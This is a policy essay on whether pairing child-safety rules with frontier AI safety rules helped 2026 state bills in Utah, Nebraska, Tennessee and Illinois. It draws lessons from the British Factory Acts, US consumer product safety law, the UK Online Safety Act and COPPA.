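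SB 315 contains no child safety duties. The earlier version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not mention child protection plans or child safety incidents, and its whistleblower section covers only catastrophic risk and violations of the Act. LegiScan's summary of the final text, *IL SB0315* (2026), also lists only duties on catastrophic risk. SB 315 omits the bundled bill's prohibition on releasing unreasonably risky models too, although the yearly outside audits it requires are similar in purpose to a section of that bill. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says legislators modeled much of SB 315 on the California and New York laws, neither of which has duties toward children.

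| State | Bundled bill | Separate bills in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | HB 286 never reached a final House vote | Chatbot bill failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska | Committee replaced the text of LB 1083, then the legislature shelved it | Chatbot law enacted |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 passed the House and died in the Senate | Chatbot bill sent to the governor |
| Illinois | HB 4705 and its Senate counterpart gave way to SB 315 | Frontier law enacted |

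### Blackburn's draft and the EU AI Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, covered much more. A December 2025 outline from her office put a duty of care on AI developers in one section and duties on catastrophic risk in the next. National Law Review reported that frontier developers would also have had to report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. By March 2026 the draft was nearly 300 pages long, according to Roll Call. The law firm Alston & Bird counted 17 titles, on subjects that included AI companions for minors, watermarks, job losses, and the registration of foreign AI developers.

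ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objected in *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) that some of the child protection provisions had little to do with AI. One would have repealed Section 230, the law that limits platforms' liability for what their users post. This is a reasonable objection to the draft, because supporters of safety tests for frontier models would also have had to take a position on the liability of every website with a comment section.

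In April, Blackburn was still calling the draft "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee" (Mitchell, 2026, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*). But none of the reported terms of her June negotiations with the White House concerned catastrophic risk, and KOSA later advanced as a separate bill. The package was split up, and the parts that advanced were the ones that already had their own supporters.

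The EU's AI Act shows that a combined law can pass. It regulates high-risk uses and models with systemic risk, and it bans some practices outright, including AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It also requires companies to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so it could in principle include widespread psychological harm to children as well as assistance with weapons.

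The Act became a bundle during negotiations. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered particular uses of AI and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added these later, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject much more urgent. A year after that release, the whole law nearly failed because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the underlying models and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. By the time negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, they had spent more than two and a half years on the Act, which probably made everyone reluctant to abandon it.

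The EU's law is the best evidence that rules on present harms can help frontier rules become law. Unlike the American bills, though, it began as a large bill that governments wanted for other reasons, and the frontier rules were added when it was already moving. Utah's drafters started with a frontier bill and added a section about children, so dropping the frontier rules would have meant dropping most of the bill. The parts of the EU's law also proved fairly easy to separate once it was in force. The 2026 amendments delayed the duties on high-risk systems but left those on the most capable models in place.

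### What bundling is supposed to gain

Supporters of bundling expect concern about children to draw attention that a frontier bill couldn't get by itself. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer that concern for children had made safety part of the conversation about AI, "as opposed to just, how do we win the race against China". Fiefia appealed to that concern on the House floor by telling the story of a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine. He said the company had released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and hadn't followed its own safety protocols.

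If that account is right, Adam's death is a reason to regulate how companies release models as well as what chatbots may say. A law that makes a company follow its published plan addresses the complaint directly. But HB 286 required developers to explain how they review risk assessments before release only in the public safety plan, and not in the child protection plan, which would have covered a case like Adam's.

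Bundling can also bring together groups that don't usually work on the same bills. It did so in Nebraska, where a Catholic organization and a family-values group testified on the same side as specialists in catastrophic AI risk. But the two religious groups also testified for the chatbot bill that the committee used as a replacement, so the committee could drop the frontier rules without disappointing them. A coalition can keep a bill's two halves together only if its members would object to losing the half that isn't their main concern, and there is no sign that these two groups would have.

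Miles Brundage argues for handling risks to children inside a larger framework because a patchwork of laws can impose conflicting requirements on companies and still leave gaps. The seven shared topics in HB 286 suggest that a larger framework is practical. A company can use the same procedures for hiring outside evaluators, updating its plan and reporting incidents, whether the risk involves self-harm or weapons.

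A shared framework handles details less well. HB 286 would have let each company decide how to protect children, as long as it published a plan and followed it. HB 438 required companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. A legislature could put that rule inside a larger framework, but the bill would be longer and give legislators more to argue about. Brundage's proposal is also for federal law with audits, which none of the four state bills tested.

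### What it costs

The usual objection to bundling is that a bill with two subjects attracts the opponents of both. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026) attacked each half of Tennessee's bill separately. It argued that the frontier rules regulated AI development, which the White House wanted to stop states from doing, and that they fell outside the child safety exemption in Trump's order. It also argued that the child safety rules would create a duty of care in practice, because parents who sued a chatbot company could show the jury its published plan, including the harms it had foreseen and what it had promised to do about them.

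The second argument is shrewd, and people who want stronger liability might count it in the bill's favor. But NetChoice and similar trade groups also oppose many child safety bills that contain no frontier rules, so bundling the two probably added few industry opponents. The White House was the opponent that mattered, and according to MultiState, it concentrated on blocking California-style safety requirements and let states proceed with chatbot rules. Including frontier rules therefore exposed the child safety provisions to pressure they might otherwise have escaped.

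Supporters of the bills had hoped that the children's provisions would instead protect the frontier provisions. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told Tennessee's AI advisory council that the bill qualified for the administration's exemptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and didn't set rules for how companies build models. But the White House had already rejected Utah's bill, which fits that description about equally well, so adding a child protection plan evidently didn't make the rest of a bill count as child safety.

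A mixed purpose can also make a bill harder to defend. An opinion article in Deseret News criticized HB 286 for treating AI models as risks to children before anyone had used them. It warned that a company developing a model to help children learn would have to publish a list of hypothetical harms, which activists would use against the company, and that the company might slow its work as a result. This argument is weak against a rule about chatbots with a million users but stronger against rules that apply to every frontier model. Because the bill contained both, its critics could choose which to discuss.

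None of the four bundled bills became law, but this is weak evidence of how much these drawbacks matter, because most bills of any kind fail. If each bill had an independent 20% chance of passing, all four would fail about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Their chances weren't independent, though, since the White House opposed this kind of bill in several states.

Comparing these bills with the frontier laws that passed is also unfair, because the states differ politically. Democrats control California, New York and Illinois, which passed frontier-only laws, while Republicans control the legislatures of Utah and Tennessee and dominate Nebraska's officially nonpartisan one. A frontier-only bill in Utah would have faced the same White House opposition without the parents' support. Illinois is the only state where a frontier-only bill and a combined bill competed in the same session. The frontier-only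 bill passed with nearly unanimous support, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, so at least in Illinois a frontier bill didn't need child safety provisions to pass.

### The accusation of smuggling

Some opponents see bundling as a trick. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a partisan attack on HB 286 and similar bills, says left-wing activists "use children to smuggle AI regulation into red states". It argues that HB 286's real targets were the largest AI developers and that its wording came from California. It also alleges that the advocacy group Encode AI gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign five days before the bill was introduced, and that the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby for it. The article traces both groups' funding to donors connected to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry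 about AI catastrophe.

The claim about the text is largely correct. Most of HB 286 comes from SB 53, and the child protection plan is a shortened copy of the public safety plan. Exempting every chatbot company that hadn't trained a frontier model would have made no sense if the aim had been only to protect children.

But the sponsors weren't smuggling in the frontier rules, because they described them openly. The bill's summary calls it a measure on transparency and whistleblower protection for frontier models. Fiefia told the committee that he wanted companies to explain how they would keep children safe and then to "tell us how you're going to keep the public safe". Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* names both aims throughout. In it, Encode AI's Adam Billen argues that families had learned from social media not to rely on technology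 companies' voluntary promises. In the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083*, the sponsor likewise says that that state's bill is meant to cover both the most widely used chatbots and the most advanced AI systems.

The accusation is fairer when applied to the polling. The backers' announcement reported that 90% of Utah voters supported making AI developers adopt protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children". Someone who cared only about children or only about weapons would say yes to that, so we can't tell from the figure how many people wanted the frontier rules. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide and who campaigned for the bill, told Deseret News that another poll had found more than 90% support for each component separately. Asking about each component is the right approach, although voters who approve of a rule in a survey may not care much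 if legislators drop it.

Yager's change of position in Tennessee suggests a more practical problem than deception, which is that frontier rules are easier to drop from a bill promoted as child protection. Yager had presented the bill that way, so if MultiState's account is right, he could give up the frontier rules and still tell parents that he had kept his word. This would have been harder for a sponsor who had spent the session arguing about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

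## Child-protection laws that grew into general regulation

Critics accused the sponsors of bundled AI bills of using children to bring in rules on something else. British cotton workers used that tactic fairly openly in the 1830s, and it eventually worked. The laws they built on began in 1802 with pauper children in textile mills. By 1910, according to the social reformer Sidney Webb's preface to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), the system covered every manual worker in every manufacturing industry.

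American law on household products and British law on online safety also seem to have grown out of narrower protections, many of them for children. These cases can show how narrow laws grow, but not how often, because they include only laws that did.

| Case | Narrow laws | General law | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British factories | 1802, pauper apprentices in textile mills | 1850 and 1853, a standard day for women and children in textile mills; other industries from the 1860s | About 50 |
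| American household products | 1953 to 1970, on fabrics, refrigerators, poisons and toys | Consumer Product Safety Act, 1972 | 19 |
| British online services | Data Protection Act 2018, which required a children's design code | Online Safety Act 2023 | 5 |

### The Factory Acts before and after inspectors

The 1802 Act limited apprentices to 12 hours of work a day and told local magistrates to appoint visitors to check the mills. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, explains that the visitors rarely reported and that mill owners increasingly failed to register. Although the Act did very little in practice, it gave later campaigners a useful precedent, because they could say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and had only to decide how far to go.

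Further Acts in 1819, 1825 and 1831 set limits for other children in cotton mills, but owners outside the main towns widely ignored them. An informer could collect half the fine, but only the workers could see inside a mill, and Hutchins and Harrison report that a worker who testified could not find another job in the district. Many adult spinners had another reason to keep quiet, because they hired the children themselves.

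The 1833 Act covered most textile mills. It limited children under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and those aged 13 to 17 to 12 hours a day. It also created four paid government inspectors, who could enter any working mill, question witnesses and make binding rules. The proposal for inspection came mainly from manufacturers who wanted to hold other factories to the hours their own already kept.

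The inspectors also had to report regularly to the government, and this may have mattered as much as their power to prosecute. Parliament put much of what they reported into the Factory Act of 1844:

| What the inspectors found | What the 1844 Act did |
| --- | --- |
| Dentists and "cow-doctors" were certifying children's ages | Let inspectors appoint the surgeons who issued certificates |
| Owners sent young workers in and out all day, so nobody could count their hours | Counted everyone's hours from when the first young worker started, and required common meal times for women and teenagers |
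| Some women worked from 5 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. | Gave women the same 12-hour limit as teenagers |
| Machinery caught women's and girls' clothing, with terrible injuries | Required owners to fence dangerous machinery |

The fencing rule addressed a different kind of harm. Parliament had hired the inspectors mainly to check children's hours, and they learned about accidents while doing so. Enforcing the schooling rules also turned several inspectors into supporters of state education. A report on women in coal mines helped too, since it had led Parliament in 1842 to ban women and young children from working underground.

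### Whose hours the campaigners wanted to cut

Manchester's cotton spinners petitioned Parliament in 1818 for a shorter day for everyone. Most politicians wouldn't limit the hours of grown men, who they thought were free to make their own contracts. But spinners needed children to join broken threads and clean the machines, so a mill that had to send the children home would have to stop. Hutchins and Harrison conclude from the speeches and evidence of the time that the workers' chief aim was to shorten the adult day.

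By 1837 the law limited younger children to about eight hours a day. Many workers were willing to let that rise to ten in exchange for a uniform ten-hour day, which is hard to explain unless they also wanted shorter hours for adults. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, was reluctant to agree. He seems to have cared mainly about the children, as did Richard Oastler, who had started the public campaign with his letters on "Yorkshire Slavery".

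Mill workers hated the 1833 Act because it let a mill employ two sets of children for eight hours each. They called this a device to satisfy public concern about children while keeping adults at work for 16 hours. In effect, they saw the law as a substitute for broader regulation, and for a time they were right. Once children had a shorter day, campaigners could no longer use them to argue for a ten-hour day. In 1841 the campaigners began to argue for limits on women's work, and in 1847 Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act, which covered women and teenagers.

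The 1833 Act was therefore a substitute for about 14 years, but it also created the inspectors who made later laws enforceable. Ashley's rival bill would have set a ten-hour limit and relied on informers, heavier fines and prison for a third offense. It would probably have failed as the earlier Acts had, because workers would still have been afraid to inform. Here, the weaker bill's better enforcement proved more valuable than a stricter limit.

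A slump in trade helped the 1847 Act by weakening the economic case against shorter hours. The economist Nassau Senior had argued that a mill made its whole profit in the last hour of the day. In his example, a mill with £100,000 of capital worked 23 half-hours a day and produced £115,000 of goods a year, or £5,000 for each half-hour. The first 20 half-hours replaced the capital, the next covered wear and tear, and the last two made the £10,000 profit. He assumed that a mill working fewer hours would still buy as much cotton. By 1847 trade was so bad that many owners couldn't keep their mills open for even ten hours, and The Times observed that opponents could hardly claim the country needed the extra two.

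The Act didn't shorten every man's workday. Owners could still run a mill at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m., so some rotated women and teenagers in shifts to keep the men supplied with helpers. One inspector counted 114 mills in his district doing this, most open for thirteen and a half hours. When the Home Secretary advised inspectors to stop prosecuting, the English inspectors replied that he had no power to suspend the law.

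A court ruled in 1850 that the wording of the law allowed the shifts. Parliament responded by fixing the working day for women and teenagers at 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. or 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. Owners then kept children in the mill after the women had left, until an 1853 Act gave children the same fixed day. By 1856 adult men made up only 26% of textile workers, so few mills could run for long without women, teenagers and children. The law still didn't limit men's hours, but it had removed most of the reason for keeping men late.

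### Doubts about the Factory Acts

Economic historians have questioned how much the Acts did for children. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) finds that the share of children in cotton mills fell significantly before 1833, partly because the industry had by then trained enough productive adults. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) treats the 1833 rules as a kind of tax on child labor. Low fines and weak enforcement may have made this tax too small to deter many employers, an argument that the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle finds "fairly convincing".

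Tuttle also quotes figures showing that the share of mill workers under 13 fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838, just as the inspectors started work, but climbed back to 10.4% by 1869. The Act probably caused some of the fall, although some parents lied about their children's ages. The 1844 Act had made young children easier to employ by lowering the minimum age to eight and arranging half-day shifts, so the later rise isn't clear evidence that the earlier Act was useless. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, also doubts that Nardinelli's economic model fits the families who sent young children to the mills.

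These doubts don't much weaken the stepping-stone argument, because a law can do little for the people it names and still lead to a broader one, as the 1802 Act did. Marvel (1977) raises a more relevant problem in *Factory Regulation*, arguing that large manufacturers wanted the 1833 Act because it hurt their smaller rivals. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarizes the reasoning. Big mills mostly ran on steam, while small ones often ran on water and relied more on children. A water mill lost time whenever the river flooded or ran low, and its owner wanted to make it up with longer days.

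If Marvel is right, the law may have spread because each extension suited firms that could already comply. Later events fit this explanation quite well. In about 1862 a group of pottery firms, including Minton and Wedgwood, asked the government to regulate child labor in their industry because some competitors would never agree to limits voluntarily. Parliament extended the law to potteries and several other trades in 1864. One manufacturer wrote afterward that 19 out of 20 of his fellow owners had opposed the law and that the same proportion would now be unwilling to lose it.

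Divisions among mill owners also helped the workers argue their case. *Accounting and social conflict* (Toms and Shepherd, 2017) shows that some owners sided with the reformers and could supply real figures on costs and profits, so opponents weren't the only source of evidence about what shorter hours would do. AI companies that support frontier laws could similarly inform legislators, who otherwise depend on opponents for estimates of what testing or security would cost.

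Some general factory regulation would probably have come anyway, because workers organized for decades and incomes were rising. But in 1850 Parliament was still suspicious of anything that openly limited men's hours. That year it narrowly rejected Ashley's attempt to include children in the fixed working day, because members thought his real aim was to restrict men. Webb believed that fixing one proven evil at a time was the only method the House of Commons would have accepted. He had campaigned for such laws himself, but he admitted the method's main fault: a century after the first Act, London's badly paid clothing and furniture workers had almost no protection.

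### American household products

Congress began regulating household products one danger at a time. Kelman (1974), in *Regulation by the numbers*, dates the first of these laws to 1953 and most of the others to the late 1960s. They covered flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys. The refrigerator law required doors that opened from the inside, because children had climbed into refrigerators and died when they couldn't get out. Some of the other laws protected adults as much as children.

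In 1967 Congress created a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to study the subject as a whole. At a Senate hearing in 1970, Senator Frank Moss described working closely with the Commission on the Child Protection and Toy Safety Act of 1969. In June 1970, about seven months after the toy law passed, the Commission went on to recommend a single law for all consumer products and an independent agency to enforce it.

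The Commission objected that Congress had regulated particular hazards in narrow groups of products and given no agency general authority over the rest. It also published a separate study, *Federal consumer safety legislation* (1970), on whether the existing programs were adequate. Its final report estimated that incidents involving consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000. Harm on that scale makes it hard to defend a system that regulates some products, such as toys, and ignores others, such as lawnmowers.

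The general law took two more years. EBSCO's *Nixon Signs Law to Protect Consumer Safety* describes hearings from May 1971 to February 1972 and a rival plan to give the work to an existing department. The Consumer Product Safety Act became law in October 1972. Congress kept the narrow laws on fabrics, poisons, refrigerators and toys instead of starting again. It moved their enforcement to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission, which also gained power over most other household products.

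But the general law might well have come without them. Congress had regulated car safety in 1966 and workplace safety in 1970, and a strong consumer movement was demanding more. At about the time the Commission was starting, a law school seminar at Indiana University produced a long *Report on Product Safety* (1967), which the White House welcomed. According to *Governing Safety*, commissioners and many other participants at the Commission's hearings doubted that voluntary industry standards could prevent injuries. None of these pressures depended on the refrigerator law. The narrow laws helped the Commission show that Congress had left gaps, but the gap would have been even larger without them.

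Some businesses also had a reason to accept a federal law, since one of its stated purposes was to develop uniform standards and reduce conflicts among state and local rules (Bunn and Barfitt, *Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972*). But a general law can still be weak. *The Subject Was Standards* (Jackson, 1977) describes widespread disappointment with the new agency because many dangerous products were still on sale more than three years later.

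### The UK design code and the Online Safety Act

The UK's children's design code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, looks like the origin of the Online Safety Act because it came first. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, led the effort to require the code through the Data Protection Act 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office wrote the code, which tells online services likely to be used by children how to protect children's data, for example by making the most private settings the default. The Online Safety Act covers illegal content that users of any age may see, and requires the largest platforms to give adults some control over what they encounter.

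The dates don't support the idea that one led to the other:

- **February 2018:** Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK Trust, begin publishing their proposal for a duty of care on social media companies.
- **May 2018:** Parliament passes the Data Protection Act, and in the same month the government signals a broad approach to online harm.
- **April 2019:** The government proposes a duty of care toward users in general.
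- **September 2020:** The design code takes effect, with a year for companies to comply.
- **October 2023:** The Online Safety Act becomes law.

The government had therefore decided on a general law before any company had to follow the children's code. *The bumpy journey to build the digital world children deserve*, a first-hand account by 5Rights Foundation, the charity Kidron founded, also describes work on the two happening at the same time.

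The general law's central idea came from elsewhere too. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Internet Harm Reduction*, say they drew on health and safety legislation, and Carnegie UK Trust's *The Online Harms White Paper* traces some of their language to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. That Act gave employers general duties toward nearly all workers and gradually replaced much of the law descended from the Factory Acts, which began by protecting children in Georgian cotton mills. The Online Safety Act may therefore owe more to those early child-protection laws than to the children's design code.

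The code did influence the part of the Act that protects children. Both the code and that part of the Act apply to services that children are likely to use, and in June 2023 a minister wrote to the House of Lords to explain how the Act's test for this would align with the code (Parkinson 2023, *Online Safety Bill*). LSE's profile *Baroness Beeban Kidron OBE* credits Kidron with uniting the Lords behind stronger protections for children and says the Act reinforced the code's focus on design. The profile is friendly to her, but the overlap in the rules makes the claim believable.

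Supporters could also point to 5Rights Foundation's *Children and Screens on UK’s Age Appropriate Design Code Impact*, which reports 91 changes by companies including YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. Baroness Harding later cited the code's success when she and Baroness Kidron argued for a children's code on AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 13 Debates between Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe*. The code therefore helped the case for another narrow law, but not for frontier regulation.

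The children's rules also held up better than the general ones as the bill went through Parliament. In November 2022 the government narrowed the bill by removing duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics said the duties threatened free speech. It kept the equivalent duties toward children, which ministers felt were the safest part to retain.

A law that protects children can benefit adults without a second law. IAPP's *Children's privacy laws and freedom of expression* explains that a service can either establish users' ages or apply the design code's standards to everyone. A company that finds age checks expensive may choose the second option. Similarly, a mill owner might close early for all workers once the children had to leave. California's SB 1119 offers chatbot companies a similar choice.

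### What made the laws grow

In each case, people wanted the general law before the narrow one had shown many results. Cotton workers wanted shorter hours for themselves, the consumer movement wanted safer products of every kind, and Woods and Perrin wanted a duty toward all users. The narrow laws gave some of these people a precedent or a list of gaps, but they didn't create the demand for general laws. Frontier regulation has such supporters too, so it meets this condition fairly well.

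Someone was also responsible for looking for gaps in the law and reporting them. The factory inspectors did this every few months, and the National Commission did it once, thoroughly. Ofcom did something similar when it explained why it couldn't fully investigate Grok. The FTC's work on image-removal complaints is less likely to reveal such gaps. A chatbot law would be more likely to grow into general regulation if it required an annual public report on serious risks that officials had noticed but had no power to address.

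Child-protection laws spread to adults most directly when children and adults depended on the same equipment. A limit on children's hours could stop a whole mill because the adults couldn't work without the children. This applies only partly to AI. If a state makes a developer test a model before children use it, everyone who uses that model may benefit. But a time limit on children's chatbot use doesn't slow the training of the next model.

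Companies' desire for uniform rules helped broaden regulation of British factories and probably of American product safety, but it could work against frontier regulation. British mill owners were all subject to one Parliament, so those who disliked unfair competition had to ask it to extend the law to their rivals. An American AI company that dislikes differing state laws can instead seek uniformity through federal preemption.

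The laws also broadened slowly, except in online safety, where the general law didn't really grow from the narrow one. Nineteen years may be too long for someone who expects dangerous models within five. The broader laws also mostly dealt with harms that people could already see. Factory inspectors met workers maimed by machines, and the National Commission could count injuries. An auditor checking a chatbot for child safety won't see the harm from an AI-enabled pandemic in the same way.

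## Child-protection laws that stayed narrow

The US Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a law covering everyone, but Congress still had not passed one by late September 2026. This case is therefore an important check on conclusions drawn from the British factory and American household product cases.

### COPPA and the request for a general law

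The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and to others whose operators have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. The operator must post a privacy policy, get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information, and let the parent see and delete it. The FTC writes and enforces the detailed rules, and state attorneys general can also sue.

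COPPA followed a 1998 FTC survey in which the agency found that 92% of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. According to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), the agency asked Congress for a law protecting children's privacy online and put off any recommendation about other sites. It soon told Congress that industry should have more time to regulate itself.

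The FTC surveyed websites again in early 2000, checking for four practices: telling people what data the site collects (notice), letting them refuse further uses of it (choice), letting them see and correct it (access), and protecting it (security).

| What the FTC found in 2000 | Random sample of 335 sites | 91 of the 100 busiest sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected personal information | 97% | 99% |
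| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Offered notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four practices, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulation program | 8% | 45% |

The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue the report, in which the majority asked Congress to require all four practices on consumer websites wherever COPPA did not already apply. In *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, Swindle (2000) called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and defended self-regulation. In *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, Leary, the other dissenter, accepted that some legislation was appropriate but thought clear notice would be enough in most cases.

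Congress seemed receptive. Senator Fritz Hollings prepared a bill that would have required all four practices, according to Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000). At a hearing that week, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee appeared interested in some kind of legislation, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

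The FTC changed its position after Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's appointee, became chairman in June 2001. That October he announced that the agency would rely on existing laws, because "we at least need a pause" before new ones (CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001)). He promised 50% more resources for privacy, and LinuxSecurity (2001) reported that the agency's privacy staff would rise from 36 to 60. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) lists more COPPA cases among the agency's new priorities. The FTC therefore planned to enforce the children's law more energetically just as it stopped asking for a general privacy law.

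### Why no general law followed

Evidence from the time mostly suggests that COPPA did not satisfy the demand for privacy rules, contrary to the pressure-valve argument. The FTC's 2000 report cited a recent study in which 82% of people in online households agreed that government should regulate how online companies use personal information. The agency also treated COPPA as a reason to go further, since it could describe exactly which sites the law left out.

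Muris's reported reasons for waiting had little to do with children. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reports that he was reluctant to regulate online companies without also regulating ordinary shops, and that he wanted better data on costs and benefits. He also said costs mattered more now that the internet was growing more slowly, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001).

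Muris's most vivid argument concerned another narrow law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which had made banks and other financial companies send their customers privacy notices. He called the result "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices" and doubted that anyone yet knew how to write a broader law based on notices. A narrow law can therefore hinder a general one by working badly and giving opponents an example, even if voters are as worried as ever. However, Muris might have reached the same decision without that example.

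Congress had also preferred narrow privacy laws long before COPPA. It regulated credit reports in 1970, the federal government's own files in 1974 and video rental records in 1988. The United States had gone decades without a general privacy law when COPPA passed, so it is hard to treat COPPA as the main reason that none followed.

COPPA may still have indirectly weakened the push for a general privacy law. It gave children's advocates, who had the most sympathetic victims, a law of their own, and left supporters of a general law to argue mainly on behalf of adults who disliked targeted advertising. If Congress had refused to protect children separately, parents might have campaigned for a law covering everyone, or children might have gone without protection too.

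Industry self-regulation explains the delay before 2000 much better, because the FTC gave it as the reason to wait in both 1998 and 1999. The share of sites with any privacy disclosure, the easiest improvement to see, rose from 14% to 88% in two years, although part of that rise may reflect a change in the sample. CBS News reported that the 2000 survey covered only sites with more than 39,000 monthly visitors.

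The change of administration best explains why Muris reversed the FTC's position in 2001, less than a year and a half after the agency had adopted it. The September 11 attacks, three weeks before his speech, also drew attention to security, although he said national security was outside the FTC's reach. But neither event explains why later Congresses didn't act. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2009–10 and 2021–22, and passed no general privacy law either time.

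By the second of those periods, state laws had made the problem harder. The FTC had acknowledged in 2001 that without federal legislation the states might pass their own, according to Washington Technology. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and 22 states had one by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A federal bill now had to replace those laws or leave companies to follow them as well. Congress has tried three times:

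- **2022:** The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have replaced most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it.
- **2024:** The American Privacy Rights Act, from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, included a right for individuals to sue. Its preemption was very broad and would have displaced some stronger state laws.
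- **2026:** The SECURE Data Act, from House Republicans, would also replace state privacy laws but would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes the privacy lawyer David Saunders, who attributes some of these failures to lawmakers from California and other states who didn't want to lose their states' laws. (Quinlan incorrectly writes that the 2022 bill failed in committee.) Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan in September that the chance of a general law that year was "vanishingly small". He listed catastrophic AI risk among the subjects competing for Congress's time.

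### The same two negotiators in June 2026

Two House bills allow an unusually close comparison between a privacy bill for children and one for everyone. Representatives Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, disagreed over the SECURE Data Act at a hearing on June 3, 2026. Pallone called its preemption "sweeping" and said it would stop Californians from deleting their data from every data broker in one step.

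Less than three weeks later they agreed on the KIDS Act, the package of children's bills that the House later passed. Their deal added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stronger laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The two men had settled their dispute over preemption for children, which they could not do for adults.

This gives some support to the substitute theory, because each party would have had more reason to compromise on a general privacy law if that had been the only way to protect children's privacy. But the deal also added a small piece of general privacy law to the child-protection bill. It created a national registry of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information about adults as well as children.

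The order of the bills matters less. The same committee moved its children's bills in December 2025 and left general privacy for the spring, as Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring* describes. But a draft of the general bill followed in April and a hearing in June, so the delay doesn't appear to have stopped it. Kerry (2026) argues in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that the draft itself made agreement harder by dropping much of what earlier bipartisan bills contained.

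### What COPPA did build

COPPA gave the FTC more than two decades of practice in regulating online companies. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York that YouTube had tracked children without their parents' consent. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to a $275 million penalty in 2022. The FTC has also updated its rules without new legislation. In 2013 it extended them to photographs, location data and identifiers used to track users across sites. In 2025 it required separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data for purposes such as targeted advertising.

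Some of these protections have reached adults. After its settlement, YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children, regardless of the viewer's age.

But most companies could comply by keeping children out. A general-audience site that asks for a date of birth and turns away anyone under 13 avoids nearly all of COPPA's duties and can treat its other users as before. Many children lie about their age. In a 2011 survey by the researcher danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13. Most of those parents had helped create it. The "actual knowledge" rule also gives companies a reason not to check too carefully whether their users are children.

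Congress may now change both the age limit and the knowledge rule. On March 5, 2026, the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent. Its sponsor, Edward Markey, wrote the original House bill in 1998 (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the bill would extend the law to users aged 13 to 16, who could give consent themselves. The Senate bill would also cover companies that should have known a user's age from "objective circumstances". House Republicans preferred to keep the old standard for smaller companies and apply a stricter one only to large platforms.

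If COPPA 2.0 becomes law, Congress will have raised the children's privacy statute's age limit by four years in 28 years. Congress is following the same pattern with AI. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved another Markey bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would require chatbots to have privacy safeguards for minors (Senator Markey's office's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026)). The bill would not protect adults, who also confide in chatbots.

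### The Communications Decency Act and section 230

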